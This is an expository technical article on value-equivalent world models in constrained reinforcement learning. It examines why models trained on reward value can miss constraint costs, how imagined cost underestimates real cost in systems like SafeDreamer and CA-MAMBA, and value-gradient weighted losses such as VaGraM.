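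A second problem with MuZero's loss is that it trains the value function along with the model. Even if the robot has a perfect model, with $q=0.1$, the program compares the value of a sampled corridor with the outcome in a real one, and the two are drawn independently. Whether the sampled corridor is clear or blocked, the real one is clear 90% of the time. The best fit therefore values both clear and blocked corridors at 0.9, which leaves the robot no reason to prefer a clear one. Subtracting the variance does not restore the separate values, because the corrected loss constrains only their average. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss for the model and training the value function separately, with an ordinary loss based on the one-step recursion.

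They first tested the correction on randomly generated problems with 50 states, using models of limited rank and 1,000 problems for each setting. The correction made no difference when transitions were nearly deterministic. As transitions became more random, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values, provided the value function was trained separately. The uncorrected MuZero-style loss did badly even in deterministic problems, because the models began training with very random predictions.

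The benefit was less consistent on harder tasks, where an agent controls a simulated humanoid or dog. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved the stochastic model's performance on the humanoid but changed little on the dog. When a value-aware loss was used to train only the model, the correction made the model's predictions more varied, as intended, but didn't noticeably reduce the value error. Deterministic models with the uncorrected version of that loss did best on the humanoid, while stochastic models did better on the dog, even though the simulator is deterministic.

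All of these agents also had an auxiliary loss that trained the model to predict the encoding of the next observation. When Voelcker and colleagues removed it, the agents struggled on the dog tasks and failed completely on the humanoid. The original MuZero had no such loss, but several later systems added one, so their models again learn partly by ordinary prediction.

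## Does a model that preserves reward also preserve constraint cost?

No, because value equivalence lets a model confuse any two states with the same reward value, even if only one of them is safe.

Suppose an action takes the hospital robot to open floor with probability 0.9 and to a spot right beside a wall with probability 0.1. The robot reaches the ward equally fast from either place, so both have a reward value of 10. Each scrape along the wall has a constraint cost of 1, and the robot scrapes the wall once whenever it ends up beside it, so the cost value is 0 on open floor and 1 beside the wall. The action itself has no immediate reward or cost, and we ignore discounting for this one step.

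| | Expected reward value | Expected cost value |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 10 | 0.1 |
| Model that always predicts open floor | 10 | 0 |
| Model that always predicts the wall | 10 | 1 |

With a cost limit of 0.05, the action has twice the permitted cost, but the first model predicts that it is perfectly safe. The second model overstates the cost. Both models, and every mixture of the two, give exactly the right reward update, so a loss based on reward value is the same for all of them. Likelihood training with enough data would have learned the correct probability of 0.1, which makes it safer in this example than the loss designed for decisions.

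The two reward values need not be equal. If the reward value beside the wall were 9.9, the model that always predicts open floor would be off by 0.01 in reward value, or 0.1%, and would still miss the whole cost. Correcting the model would barely reduce the error that training on reward value minimizes.

Reward value carries information about a hazard when an accident also ends a delivery robot's trip, because the robot then loses the reward for the delivery. But designers who state the reward and the limits separately, as Achiam and colleagues recommend, remove the penalty for harm from the reward, which makes it easier for a model trained only on reward to ignore the harm.

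### Matching the penalised value at one multiplier

One repair is to train the model on the penalised value that the policy maximises, $V_R-\lambda V_C$. With $\lambda=5$, this value is 10 on open floor and $10-5=5$ beside the wall, so the true average is $0.9\times10+0.1\times5=9.5$. The model that always predicts open floor gives 10, so the new loss detects the error.

Another wrong model goes undetected because it gets the reward value right. Suppose the corridor also has a third state, a slow stretch with a reward value of 8 and a cost value of 0. A model that assigns probability 0.75 to open floor and 0.25 to the slow stretch gives $0.75\times10+0.25\times8=9.5$, the correct value. It has replaced an occasional scrape with an occasional delay that lowers the expected reward value by the same amount.

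But the multiplier changes during training. At a multiplier of 20, the true penalised value is $0.9\times10+0.1\times(10-20)=8$, while the model still gives 9.5 because it predicts no cost. Suppose the robot could also take a detour with a reward value of 9 and no cost. It should switch to the detour once the multiplier exceeds 10, but the model gives the route past the wall a higher value at every multiplier.

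If the algorithm updates the multiplier from imagined cost, the estimate is 0, which is below the limit, and the multiplier falls to zero. If it uses real cost, the estimate is 0.1 and the multiplier keeps rising, but the policy does not change. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) sets the multiplier from real episodes and describes a one-step problem with this second outcome. The model's cost predictor misses an unsafe action, so the policy has no direction in which to reduce its cost, and the multiplier grows without bound while the policy stays unsafe.

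### Matching the two values separately

For a fixed policy $\pi$, there is a simple condition that works at every multiplier. Write the model's errors in the two averages as

$$e_R=\sum_{s'}(p-\hat p)(s')\,V_R^\pi(s'),\qquad e_C=\sum_{s'}(p-\hat p)(s')\,V_C^\pi(s').$$

Averaging is linear, so the error in the penalised value is

$$\sum_{s'}(p-\hat p)(s')\,\big(V_R^\pi(s')-\lambda V_C^\pi(s')\big)=e_R-\lambda\,e_C .$$

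In the example with the slow stretch, $e_R=10-9.5=0.5$ and $e_C=0.1-0=0.1$. The error is $0.5-0.1\lambda$, which is zero only when the multiplier $\lambda$ is 5. A model that predicts immediate reward and cost correctly, and matches reward value and cost value separately, has $e_R=e_C=0$, so its error is zero at every multiplier. This is a special case of Grimm and colleagues' result that a model that is right for two functions is right for every weighted sum of them.

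Matching the penalised value at two different multipliers would also be enough, because the error is a straight line in the multiplier, and a straight line that is zero at two points is zero everywhere. In practice, this works badly if the multipliers are close together. With errors of up to 0.1 at multipliers of 5 and 6, the cost value could be off by up to 0.2, twice the true cost in the example. With the same errors at multipliers of 0 and 20, it could be off by at most 0.01.

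If both matches hold in every state, the one-step guarantee extends to the whole trip. The true cost value then satisfies the model's recursion, which has only one solution when the discount factor is below 1, so this policy's imagined cost equals its real cost. The argument also works if reward and cost have different discount factors. Each additional limit adds one more function to match.

The extra condition still leaves the model plenty of freedom. In an environment with 68 states, the next-state probabilities from any one state have 67 degrees of freedom, and matching two functions for a single policy removes only two.

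If the model is stochastic, the program also needs the variance correction from Voelcker and colleagues. Without it, the single-sample loss on cost value is lowest for a model that never predicts the wall, so adding a cost term can select the model it was meant to rule out.

### Improving the policy can break the match

The functions $V_R^\pi$ and $V_C^\pi$ are defined for one policy, but the model is meant to help find a better one. Suppose the robot's current policy is to creep along slowly, so it never scrapes anything, and open floor and the spot beside the wall both have a reward value of 8 and a cost value of 0. A model that always predicts open floor then matches both values exactly.

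The algorithm now uses this model to evaluate full speed. In the model, the reward value rises from 8 to 10 and the cost stays at 0, so speeding up looks strictly better. In reality, a fast robot beside the wall scrapes it, so the action has an expected cost of 0.1. The model's predictions are the same as before, but the policy has changed, and this changes the cost value of the state that the model leaves out.

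Refitting the model after each policy update would correct this error, but only once the robot had driven fast enough to record some scrapes. Avoiding the error in advance requires a model that is right for every policy the algorithm might consider. Grimm and colleagues pointed out that leaving out even one policy can make the algorithm miss the optimal policy. Under a cost limit, leaving one out can also be dangerous. If the model underestimates the cost of a single unsafe policy, that policy may look best, and an optimiser searching for high reward at low predicted cost is quite likely to find it.

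If an agent estimates both reward value and cost value as weighted sums of the same fixed features, it still needs only a model that predicts the average of those features correctly. However, features chosen to estimate reward may be identical on open floor and beside the wall. The agent then cannot represent the difference in cost, even with a perfect model.

### Why deterministic policies are no longer enough

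With reward alone, it is enough for a model to value every deterministic policy correctly. With a cost limit, this is no longer enough, because the best policy may be random. The route past the wall has a reward value of 10 and a cost of 0.1, while the detour has a reward value of 9 and no cost. If the limit is 0.05, the best deterministic choice is the detour. But a robot that tosses a fair coin between the two routes earns 9.5 on average, with an expected cost of exactly 0.05.

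A model can be right for every deterministic policy and wrong for such a mixture. Grimm and colleagues constructed an example for reward, in which only a randomised policy can go back and forth between two of the states. A crossing shows what this can do to a cost limit. At each step the robot either waits, which leaves it where it is, or crosses, which completes the delivery for a reward of 10 and has an expected cost of 0.1. A faulty model predicts that a robot that waits once will shut down for good. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values are:

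| Policy | Reward value, real | Reward value, model | Cost value, real | Cost value, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cross | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 9.9 | 5 | 0.099 | 0.05 |

The model predicts the correct reward and cost for both deterministic policies. In the model, the coin-tossing robot crosses only half the time, but in reality it keeps waiting and tossing again until it crosses. With a cost limit of 0.05, the coin toss is the best feasible policy in the model, but its real cost is almost twice the limit.

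### Is there a definition for constrained problems?

There seems to be no published definition of value equivalence for constrained problems. A natural candidate extends proper value equivalence to both values:

$$\tilde V_R^\pi=V_R^\pi\quad\text{and}\quad\tilde V_C^\pi=V_C^\pi\qquad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi,$$

where the tildes mark values inside the model. If $\Pi$ contains all policies, including randomised ones, then the same policies meet the limit in the model and in reality, and each earns the same return in both. The best feasible policy in the model is therefore also the best feasible policy in reality. The condition is as impractical to check as its counterpart for reward.

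Some systems come close to this in practice. Latyshev and colleagues call their world model value-equivalent, and its loss has separate terms for immediate reward, reward value, immediate cost and cost value. Another term pulls each predicted internal state towards the encoding of the real next state. The value terms concern the current policy, so they do not guarantee correct values for later policies.

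On seven simulated robot tasks, the average cost per episode after five million steps was between 0.3 and 5.4. TD-MPC2, which supplied the basic design, has no cost terms, and its average cost was between 34 and 179. But TD-MPC2 also ignores cost when it chooses actions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the model. A more informative test added a decoder and trained the model to reconstruct its observations as well. Safety did not improve and reward fell significantly, which suggests that on these tasks the model was missing little safety information that reconstruction could have supplied.

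Latyshev and colleagues also found that a standard way of estimating reward value is unsafe for cost value. Agents tend to overestimate reward value, so the method trains five estimates and uses the lower of two chosen at random. Taking the minimum for cost value made the agent underestimate its cost and violate the constraints. Taking the maximum made it overestimate cost and perform worse, so they settled on the average.

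Shmueli and Shperberg likewise estimate reward and cost separately, so changing the multiplier only reweights the two estimates, which remain valid. They also give a reason to train the world model itself to predict cost. Without that training signal, the model's internal state need not encode cost, so a cost-value estimate computed from it may lack necessary information.

*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) takes a more formal approach, bounding how far a learned model's behaviour can differ from the environment's. Its bounds account for state labels and the discounted probability of reaching labelled states, as well as value. If engineers label the states in which the robot touches the wall, a model can no longer omit those states just because they leave the reward unchanged. However, the guarantee on how closely states match their encodings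 is an average, so it may still be loose for a rare state.

### Limits on probability and on the worst trips

So far the limit has applied to expected cost, but some limits restrict how often accidents happen or how bad the worst trips are. A model can get the expected cost right and these quantities wrong. Suppose under some policy one real trip in a hundred has ten collisions and the rest have none, while in the model one trip in ten has a single collision and the rest have none. Both average 0.1 collisions per trip, but the model overstates how often trips have collisions and understates how bad the worst trips are.

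| | Environment | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per trip | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Trips with any collision | 1% | 10% |
| Average collisions in the worst 5% of trips | 2 | 1 |

The model would lead us to wrongly reject the policy if the constraint allows collisions on at most 5% of trips, and to wrongly accept it if the constraint allows an average of at most 1.5 collisions over the worst 5% of trips.

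The last row of the table is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a total cost $C$ and a share $\alpha$ of the worst trips, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac1\alpha\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of trips do not exceed. In the environment, the worst 5% consists of 1% with ten collisions and 4% with none, which averages 2. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) applies this measure to the distribution of cost.

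A designer can turn a limit on the probability of any collision back into a limit on expected cost by assigning a cost of 1 to the first collision of a trip and 0 to later ones, and having the state record whether a collision has happened. Without discounting, the expected cost then equals the probability of at least one collision, and matching cost value works as before. The model must be trained on this new cost, because matching the old one doesn't guarantee matching the new one.

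Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem for returns. In their example, one action gives a return spread evenly between −2 and 2, but a proper value-equivalent model predicts a return of exactly 0, which the usual definition accepts because the averages match. An agent that dislikes variance should always take the other action, but all policies look equally good in the model. Kastner and colleagues proved that planning in such models is reliable in general only if the agent's objective is an increasing function of the average return.

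The loss can be large. Suppose one action returns 0 with probability 0.05 and 100 otherwise, and the model predicts its average, 95, with certainty. A second action always returns 94. An agent that maximises its average return in the worst 5% of cases should take the second action, but the model leads it to take the first, whose worst 5% of cases average 0.

One remedy is a model that matches the whole distribution of returns for every policy. Kastner and colleagues proved that such a model is sufficient for any risk measure. If it also matched the distribution of cost for every policy, it would preserve any limit that depends only on that distribution. But a full distribution has infinitely many degrees of freedom, and Kastner and colleagues consider such a model intractable to learn.

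Their practical version matches a chosen list of statistics, such as the mean and the variance. If the risk measure is a weighted sum of those statistics plus a constant, the best policy in the model is also the best in reality, by the same linearity argument applied to statistics instead of values. The designer has to choose the risk measure before training, because a model that matches the mean and variance of cost can still be wrong about the worst 5% of costs.

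In three small environments, Kastner and colleagues trained models to match the first two moments of the return, meaning its average and the average of its square. They then planned for the average of the worse half of returns. These models led to better results than proper value-equivalent ones, even though the theorem does not cover this case, because two moments do not determine the average of the worse half. In a simulated option-trading task with only 10,000 interactions, adding a model that matched statistics improved the algorithm's results whenever the objective covered less than about the worst 80% of outcomes. A proper value-equivalent model did poorly when the objective covered only the worst few outcomes.

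These experiments put risk into the objective and had no separate cost limit. The practical loss also compares the statistics of one recorded next state with those of one state drawn from the model. Voelcker and colleagues later showed that this kind of comparison favours overly certain predictions when the model is stochastic. This is a particular problem when the agent needs the model to predict how widely outcomes vary.

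## If a policy keeps its limit inside the model, does it keep it in reality?

A policy that keeps its limit inside the model often exceeds it in reality. Shmueli and Shperberg compared imagined cost with real cost in 18 training runs, and the imagined cost was lower in 17. This is a problem because most safe agents with a world model use imagined cost to train their policy or choose their plans.

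Such agents usually keep likelihood training and add a cost predictor, a cost critic, and a multiplier. The cost predictor is an extra output of the world model that estimates the immediate constraint cost, and the cost critic estimates the cost value.

### SafeDreamer and later systems

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added these parts to the third version of Dreamer. Its model learns to reconstruct camera images and predict reward and cost, with equal weight on each. One variant trains a policy on 15-step imagined rollouts and sets the multiplier from imagined cost. Another plans at every step and sets the multiplier from the cost of real episodes.

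The planning variant scales up the predicted cost of a 15-step plan to a whole episode and compares the result with the limit. In an episode of 1,000 steps with a limit of 2, a plan passes only if its total predicted cost is below 0.03. A cost predictor that outputs 0.002 per step on safe ground would rule out every plan. This sensitivity is why Huang and colleagues set the limit to 2 even though they were aiming for zero. For the variant that trains a policy, they sum the imagined cost estimates instead of averaging them because they found that summing brought real cost closer to zero. In both variants, the limit inside the model is partly a setting to tune.

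With this tuning, SafeDreamer kept real cost low. On five image-based tasks in which a simulated robot must reach goals and avoid obstacles, the policy-training variant earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier constrained version of Dreamer, with 94.3% less cost. In a racing game where skidding counts as cost, its average cost was 0.04 per episode, compared with 580 for ordinary Dreamer, and its reward was less than 2% lower. In a driving simulator, it reached its destination in all ten tests, with an average cost of 2.2.

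Latyshev and colleagues got less favourable results when they ran SafeDreamer beside their own method, using position and distance readings instead of images:

| Task | SafeDreamer: cost | SafeDreamer: reward | Latyshev and colleagues: cost | Latyshev and colleagues: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal 1 | 10.3 | 12.0 | 1.5 | 26.9 |
| Point robot, goal 2 | 0 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 13.7 |
| Point robot, push | 7.3 | 12.5 | 1.8 | 18.7 |
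| Point robot, buttons | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| Car, goal 1 | 0 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 31.3 |
| Dog-like robot, goal 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 19.0 |
| Ant-like robot, goal 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 38.9 |

Judged by a limit of 2, each method succeeds on five of seven tasks, but several of SafeDreamer's zeros come from agents that hardly attempted the task. On the ant task, SafeDreamer could not start collecting data properly because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps.

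The two teams also got different results on reconstruction. Huang and colleagues' agent failed to reduce cost without the image-reconstruction loss, whereas Latyshev and colleagues found that adding a decoder did not improve safety. The difference in inputs may explain this, since distance readings already give the agent the obstacles' locations, while a model that works from images has to learn to find them.

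Latyshev and colleagues also tried fixed thresholds for the planner. With a three-step horizon, a threshold of 1 per plan allows about 70 violations over a 200-step episode. Including the critic's long-term estimate made the threshold too strict early in training. The policy is still unsafe then, so the estimate is high, almost no plan passes, and the agent barely explores.

Several newer systems apply their limit to a quantity that exists only inside the model. *SafeDojo* predicts the probability of contact at each step and averages the 16 highest values in a rollout. Its multiplier holds this average to a budget of 0.2 without using any real cost. This budget does not correspond to any particular collision rate, and a rollout with three certain contacts and no other risk stays within it, scoring $3/16\approx0.19$. Training this way still helped, and on the main benchmark the share of episodes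 that completed the task without a collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than with the best competing method.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, constrain a weighted sum of predicted cost and model uncertainty. Their agent also hands control to an expert driver when this sum gets too high, so its safety does not depend on the multiplier alone. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) uses a method closer to SafeDreamer's, with a multiplier and with reward and cost critics trained on imagined drives.

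### Where the gap comes from

Shmueli and Shperberg worked out exactly how imagined cost can differ from real cost. Their system, CA-MAMBA, trains teams of agents on imagined rollouts and uses the cost of real episodes to set one multiplier for the whole team. They tested it on StarCraft battles, where the cost is the number of units lost, and on simulated robots, where each step above a speed limit adds to the cost.

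Fix a policy and run it for $H$ steps from the same starting states, once in reality and once in the model. Let $\hat c$ be the predicted immediate cost and $\hat V_k(s)$ the cost that the model expects over the next $k$ steps from state $s$. Then

$$J_C-\hat J_C=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(B_c(t)+\gamma B_V(t)\big),$$

$$B_c(t)=\mathbb E\big[c-\hat c\,\big],\qquad B_V(t)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(p-\hat p\big)(s')\;\hat V_{H-t-1}(s')\Big].$$

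Here $B_c$ is the bias of the cost predictor, and $B_V$ is the model's one-step bias in predicting the remaining cost. Both are averages over the states and actions that occur in reality at step $t$.

To see why this holds, we can consider running the policy in reality for the first $t$ steps and in the model for the rest. With $t=0$ the expected cost is the imagined cost, and with $t=H$ it is the real cost. Moving one more step from the model to reality replaces one predicted cost and one predicted transition with real ones. This changes the total by exactly $\gamma^t(B_c(t)+\gamma B_V(t))$, and these changes add up to the gap between the real and imagined costs.

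Suppose the hospital robot's next move takes it beside a wall with probability 0.1, and it then scrapes the wall at a cost of 1. The model assigns a probability of only 0.04 to the robot ending up beside the wall, and its cost predictor outputs 0.8 there. Ignoring discounting, the real expected cost is 0.1 and the imagined expected cost is $0.04\times0.8=0.032$, a gap of 0.068. The error in the cost prediction accounts for $0.1\times(1-0.8)=0.02$ of this gap, and the error in the transition prediction accounts for $(0.1-0.04)\times0.8=0.048$.

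The bias $B_V$ is a failure of value equivalence for cost. It has the same form as the cost-value error $e_C$, but uses the model's own estimate of remaining cost instead of the true cost value. $B_V$ is zero if the model averages that estimate correctly, even if it predicts everything else badly.

Because $B_V$ is computed from the model's own estimate $\hat V$, it can be small even when the model underestimates the chance of ending up beside the wall. If the cost predictor output 0 there, $\hat V$ would be 0 everywhere, $B_V$ would be 0, and the whole gap of 0.1 would appear in $B_c$. A small $B_V$ is therefore reassuring only if the cost predictor assigns a cost to the hazard.

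The formula covers only the simulated steps. When training adds the critic's estimate at the end of a rollout, any bias in that estimate also contributes to the gap.

### Why the safety margin could not be used

If we could bound both kinds of error, we could keep imagined cost far enough below the limit to guarantee the real cost. Let $\epsilon_c$ be a bound on the size of the cost predictor's average bias. Let $\epsilon_P$ bound the average transition error, measured by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If costs lie in a range of width $c_{\max}$, then

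$$\big|J_C-\hat J_C\big|\;\le\;13.1\,\epsilon_c+83.2\,c_{\max}\,\epsilon_P$$

for the 14 steps and the discount factor of 0.99 that CA-MAMBA uses. With the steps numbered from 0 to 13, the first coefficient is the sum of $0.99^t$ and the second is the sum of $t\times0.99^t$. The transition error has the larger coefficient because a wrong transition early in the rollout can affect the cost of every later step.

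On the robot tasks, the cost predictor's term was only about 0.05. The limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode is about 0.33 per 14-step rollout, which leaves 0.28 for the transition term. Since $c_{\max}$ is about 1, even a policy with no imagined cost would need a transition error below about 0.003. Once the transition error exceeds 0.16, the margin is larger than any gap a model could produce.

The training logs could not show whether the transition error was that small. They recorded the divergence between the model's prediction of its next internal state and its revised estimate after the next observation. For each agent this was between 3.2 and 6.5 nats, a unit of information. The standard conversion gives an upper bound on total variation of at least 1.27, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. A direct estimate gave about 0.7. Even a perfect model would score above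 zero on this measure, because a new observation can change the best possible prediction. For example, before the hospital robot turns a blind corner, the model can at best predict the probability that someone is there, and that probability changes once the robot sees round the corner.

Teams have a further source of error because CA-MAMBA's model draws each agent's next state independently. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway and always coordinate so that exactly one goes first, with each equally likely to be the one. A model with the correct probabilities for each robot still predicts that both enter together a quarter of the time. Shmueli and Shperberg proved that the team's transition error is at most the sum of the agents' separate errors plus a term for correlations between agents.

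### How large was the gap?

They could still measure the gap directly, by comparing imagined cost with real cost over 14 steps. They spread each episode's real cost evenly over its length, so this is a check on averages and would miss short bursts of cost. These are the three settings with the clearest results, averaged over three runs each:

| Setting | Imagined cost | Real cost | Share of real cost missing |
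|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, eight marines a side, limit 0 | 0.728 | 1.083 | 33% |
| Two-legged robot, limit 25, multiplier starting near 0 | 0.037 | 0.056 | 35% |
| Two-legged robot, limit 25, multiplier starting at 1 | 0.092 | 0.281 | 67% |

Shmueli and Shperberg quote the first two results when they say the model under-predicts real cost by about a third. The 35% figure is uncertain because the three runs gave 68%, 23% and 4%. In the last row, a policy with a real cost of about 21 per episode would appear in the model to have a cost of about 7. In the remaining three settings, the model missed more than three quarters of the cost, but real cost was so close to zero that the percentages mean little. The one run without under-prediction also had almost no real cost.

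In the StarCraft runs, the cost predictor's average bias was less than 1% of real cost, so it was not the main source of the gap. The estimated $B_V$ was positive in all three runs, which means the model predicted next states that would lead to too little cost. The estimate is more reliable for the direction of this error than for its size, because it used the critic, which also counts cost beyond the 14 steps. For the two-legged robot, the estimated biases explained only about a tenth of the gap, so the source of that gap remains unclear.

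### Should imagined or real cost set the multiplier?

A multiplier driven by imagined cost stops rising when the imagined cost reaches the limit. If the model misses a third of the real cost, an imagined cost of 25 corresponds to a real cost of 37.5. A multiplier driven by real cost keeps rising while the real cost is above the limit, so it can settle only where the policy meets the real limit.

There is also a guarantee for the average over training. Each update raises the multiplier by at least $\eta(C_k-d)$, where $C_k$ is the real cost of episode $k$. Adding up $K$ updates gives

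$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(C_k-d)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\eta K}.$$

If the multiplier stops growing, the average excess over the limit shrinks towards zero, but the guarantee is weak in a short run. CA-MAMBA's step size is effectively $4\times10^{-5}$ per episode, and on the two-legged robot the multiplier ended at 0.44 after about 1,000 episodes, so the bound allows the average cost to exceed the limit by 11.

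The policy itself still trains on imagined cost, but some errors in that cost are harmless. The algorithm rescales its estimates of how much each action adds to reward and to cost so that both have the same spread. If the model predicted exactly two thirds of the real cost everywhere, the rescaling would remove the error. Errors that differ from state to state generally change the policy.

Shmueli and Shperberg compared several ways of setting the multiplier. In the table, PID is a controller that also reacts to the size of the current violation and how it is changing. The two-legged robot's results are average costs per episode, and two sets of runs used a fixed multiplier of 1.

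| Multiplier | StarCraft, limit 0: cost | StarCraft: battles won | Two-legged robot, limit 5 | Two-legged robot, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From imagined cost | 2.49 | 95% | 29.1 | 87.0 |
| From real cost | 2.05 | 95% | 18.2 | 16.6 |
| From real cost, PID | 8.00 | 0% | 6.1 | 25.3 |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% | 0.6 / 2.4 | 2.7 / 1.2 |
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 | 63% | 474 | 400 |

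Using real cost looks better, but the evidence is limited. The StarCraft difference is about as large as the variation between runs. It is much larger on the two-legged robot with a limit of 25, but the three imagined-cost runs varied widely and one of them met the limit. With a limit of 5, two of the three imagined-cost runs met the limit, compared with one of the three real-cost runs. A one-third error is also too small to explain an average of 87. Either the model underestimated the cost by far more in those runs, or the multiplier was too slow.

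SafeDreamer's low costs show that a multiplier driven by imagined cost can work when developers tune the limit and the cost estimate. They have to check the real cost to do this, so real measurements still affect the multiplier, though less directly.

### Limits met and missed

CA-MAMBA did not meet a limit of zero casualties on any StarCraft map. Of the 12 configurations with a nonzero limit, it met 5 after 100,000 interactions. The stronger of two methods without a world model needed a million interactions to meet 5, and met 8 after five million.

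On the robots, CA-MAMBA met the limit of 25 in all three tasks after a million interactions, with average costs of 17.4, 0.5 and 16.6. With much tighter limits of 0.2, 1 and 5, it exceeded all three, with average costs of 24.3, 2.5 and 18.2. The stronger model-free method met all three tight limits, but took ten million interactions.

A low final cost can also hide violations during training. On one four-legged robot, the average cost reached 83 after 800,000 interactions before falling back below 25. Over the first million interactions, CA-MAMBA exceeded the limit by a total of about 14,500. One method without a model had almost no excess, though it was learning slowly and its robot had barely begun to move.

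Shmueli and Shperberg blame the multiplier for much of the trouble with tight limits. Their main evidence comes from fixing the multiplier at 1, which gives reward and cost equal weight. With the same kind of world model and cost estimates, all six runs on the two-legged robot ended with a cost below 5 and about the same reward as with the learned multiplier. In StarCraft, fixing the multiplier lowered the cost from 5.28 to 1.75 and raised the share of battles won from 63% to 97%. The model's cost estimates must therefore contain useful information.

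The learned multiplier starts near zero and moves slowly. At a step size of $4\times10^{-5}$ per episode, it reaches 1 only after cost has exceeded the limit by a total of about 25,000 units. With a step size ten times larger, the policy met the limit of 5 on the two-legged robot but earned 25% less reward. The slow response is a serious drawback of relying on real cost for the hospital robot, because the multiplier rises only after real collisions.

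Setting a high multiplier doesn't solve the problem either. With the multiplier at 5, the StarCraft agents learned to avoid combat. They won no battles, and because the cost also includes surviving units when a battle ends with enemies alive, they incurred the full cost of 8. PID control failed in the same way.

These experiments do not fully rule out a fault in the model. They cover one task per benchmark, with three runs per setting, and no multiplier brought casualties to zero. Shmueli and Shperberg also did not measure how often the cost predictor recognises the steps on which a unit is lost, and the small average bias does not show this. Suppose units are lost at an average rate of 0.083 per step, and the predictor outputs 0.083 for every state and action. Its average bias is zero, and $B_V$ is zero too because the remaining cost is the same from every state. Imagined cost equals real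 cost for the current policy, but the model provides no information about how to reduce it. The experiments with a fixed multiplier rule out this extreme case, but the predictor could still miss many of the losses.

### When the cost predictor misses the hazard

In Shmueli and Shperberg's one-step problem, no multiplier can correct the policy. The agent chooses between two actions under a cost limit of 0. The model predicts reward correctly, but its training data never included the unsafe event, so its cost predictor outputs 0 for both actions.

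| Action | Reward | Real cost | Predicted cost | True penalised value | Penalised value in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0$ | $0$ |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 | $1-\lambda$ | $1$ |

With the true cost, the safe action is better whenever the multiplier is above 1. In the model, the unsafe action is worth 1 and the safe action 0 at every multiplier, so the policy always chooses the unsafe one. If the multiplier is updated with real cost, it rises by $\eta$ after every episode, indefinitely. If it is updated with imagined cost, it does not change, and the policy appears to meet the limit because its imagined cost is 0.

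The cost predictor's bias on the unsafe action is $1-0=1$, so this policy would fail certification if the safety margin were computed correctly. But computing that bias requires a record of the unsafe event, and the training data contained none.

The example keeps the model fixed, but an agent that continued learning from real episodes would take the unsafe action, record a cost of 1 and refit its cost predictor. Because CA-MAMBA rescales its cost estimates, even a predicted cost of 0.01 would favour the safe action in this two-action problem once the multiplier exceeded 1. In a larger problem, such a small predicted cost could easily be masked by other differences in cost.

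The failure can persist when the model is never trained on the missing data. For example, SafeDojo trains its policy inside a world model and safety predictor already fitted to 1,500 simulated trajectories for each group of tasks. Half of those trajectories contain collisions, so the predictor is less likely to miss a common kind of contact. If it does miss one, policy training can't reveal the error, because the policy and the multiplier depend on the same predictions.

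## Can the training loss be weighted towards the errors that matter?

An engineer can keep an ordinary prediction loss and multiply each error by a weight, so that a small model is most accurate where mistakes do harm. Lambert and colleagues weighted transitions by their distance from an expert's trajectory, which requires an expert. Later methods derive the weights from what the agent already has, such as its value function or current policy. Their designers were trying to raise reward, and staying within a cost limit requires different weights.

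### From value error to value gradient

The value-aware loss compares the value of the predicted next state with the value of the recorded one. In 2022, Voelcker and colleagues gave two reasons why it often does worse than likelihood in practice. First, the agent learns its value function from recorded states, so the function is unreliable far from the data. A model can reach a low loss by predicting a state that never occurs, as long as the value function gives that state the same value as the recorded one. Second, the model can get stuck there. When the agent updates its value function, the value of the impossible state changes, and gradient descent may not lead the model's prediction back to the recorded state.

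Both problems appeared on a simulated pendulum. A network with 16 hidden neurons soon fitted the first value function, but it predicted states the pendulum could never reach, and it diverged when the value function changed. A linear model trained with the same loss stayed stable.

The remedy, called VaGraM, never evaluates the value function at the prediction. Write $e=\hat s'-s'$ for the error in the predicted next state and $g=\nabla V(s')$ for the slope of the value function at the recorded one. For small errors, squaring the slope approximation from earlier (a first-order Taylor expansion) gives

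$$\big(V(\hat s')-V(s')\big)^2\approx\Big(\sum_j g_j e_j\Big)^2 .$$

The right-hand side depends on the value function only where the agent has data. But it has false solutions of its own, because errors in different dimensions can cancel. In a state with $n$ dimensions, the errors that cancel exactly form a hyperplane with $n-1$ dimensions, which extends arbitrarily far from the recorded state, beyond where the approximation holds.

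To remove these solutions, VaGraM uses the fact that the square of a sum of $n$ numbers is at most $n$ times the sum of their squares:

$$\Big(\sum_j g_j e_j\Big)^2\;\le\; n\sum_j g_j^2\,e_j^2 .$$

It minimises the sum on the right, which is squared error with each dimension scaled by the squared slope of the value in that dimension. Only the recorded state has zero loss, unless one of the slopes is zero.

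Take a state with two dimensions and a gradient of $(10,\,0.1)$:

| Error in the prediction | Squared error | Taylor loss, $(10e_1+0.1e_2)^2$ | VaGraM, $100e_1^2+0.01e_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,0)$ | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| $(0,\,1)$ | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| $(1,\,-100)$ | 10,001 | 0 | 200 |

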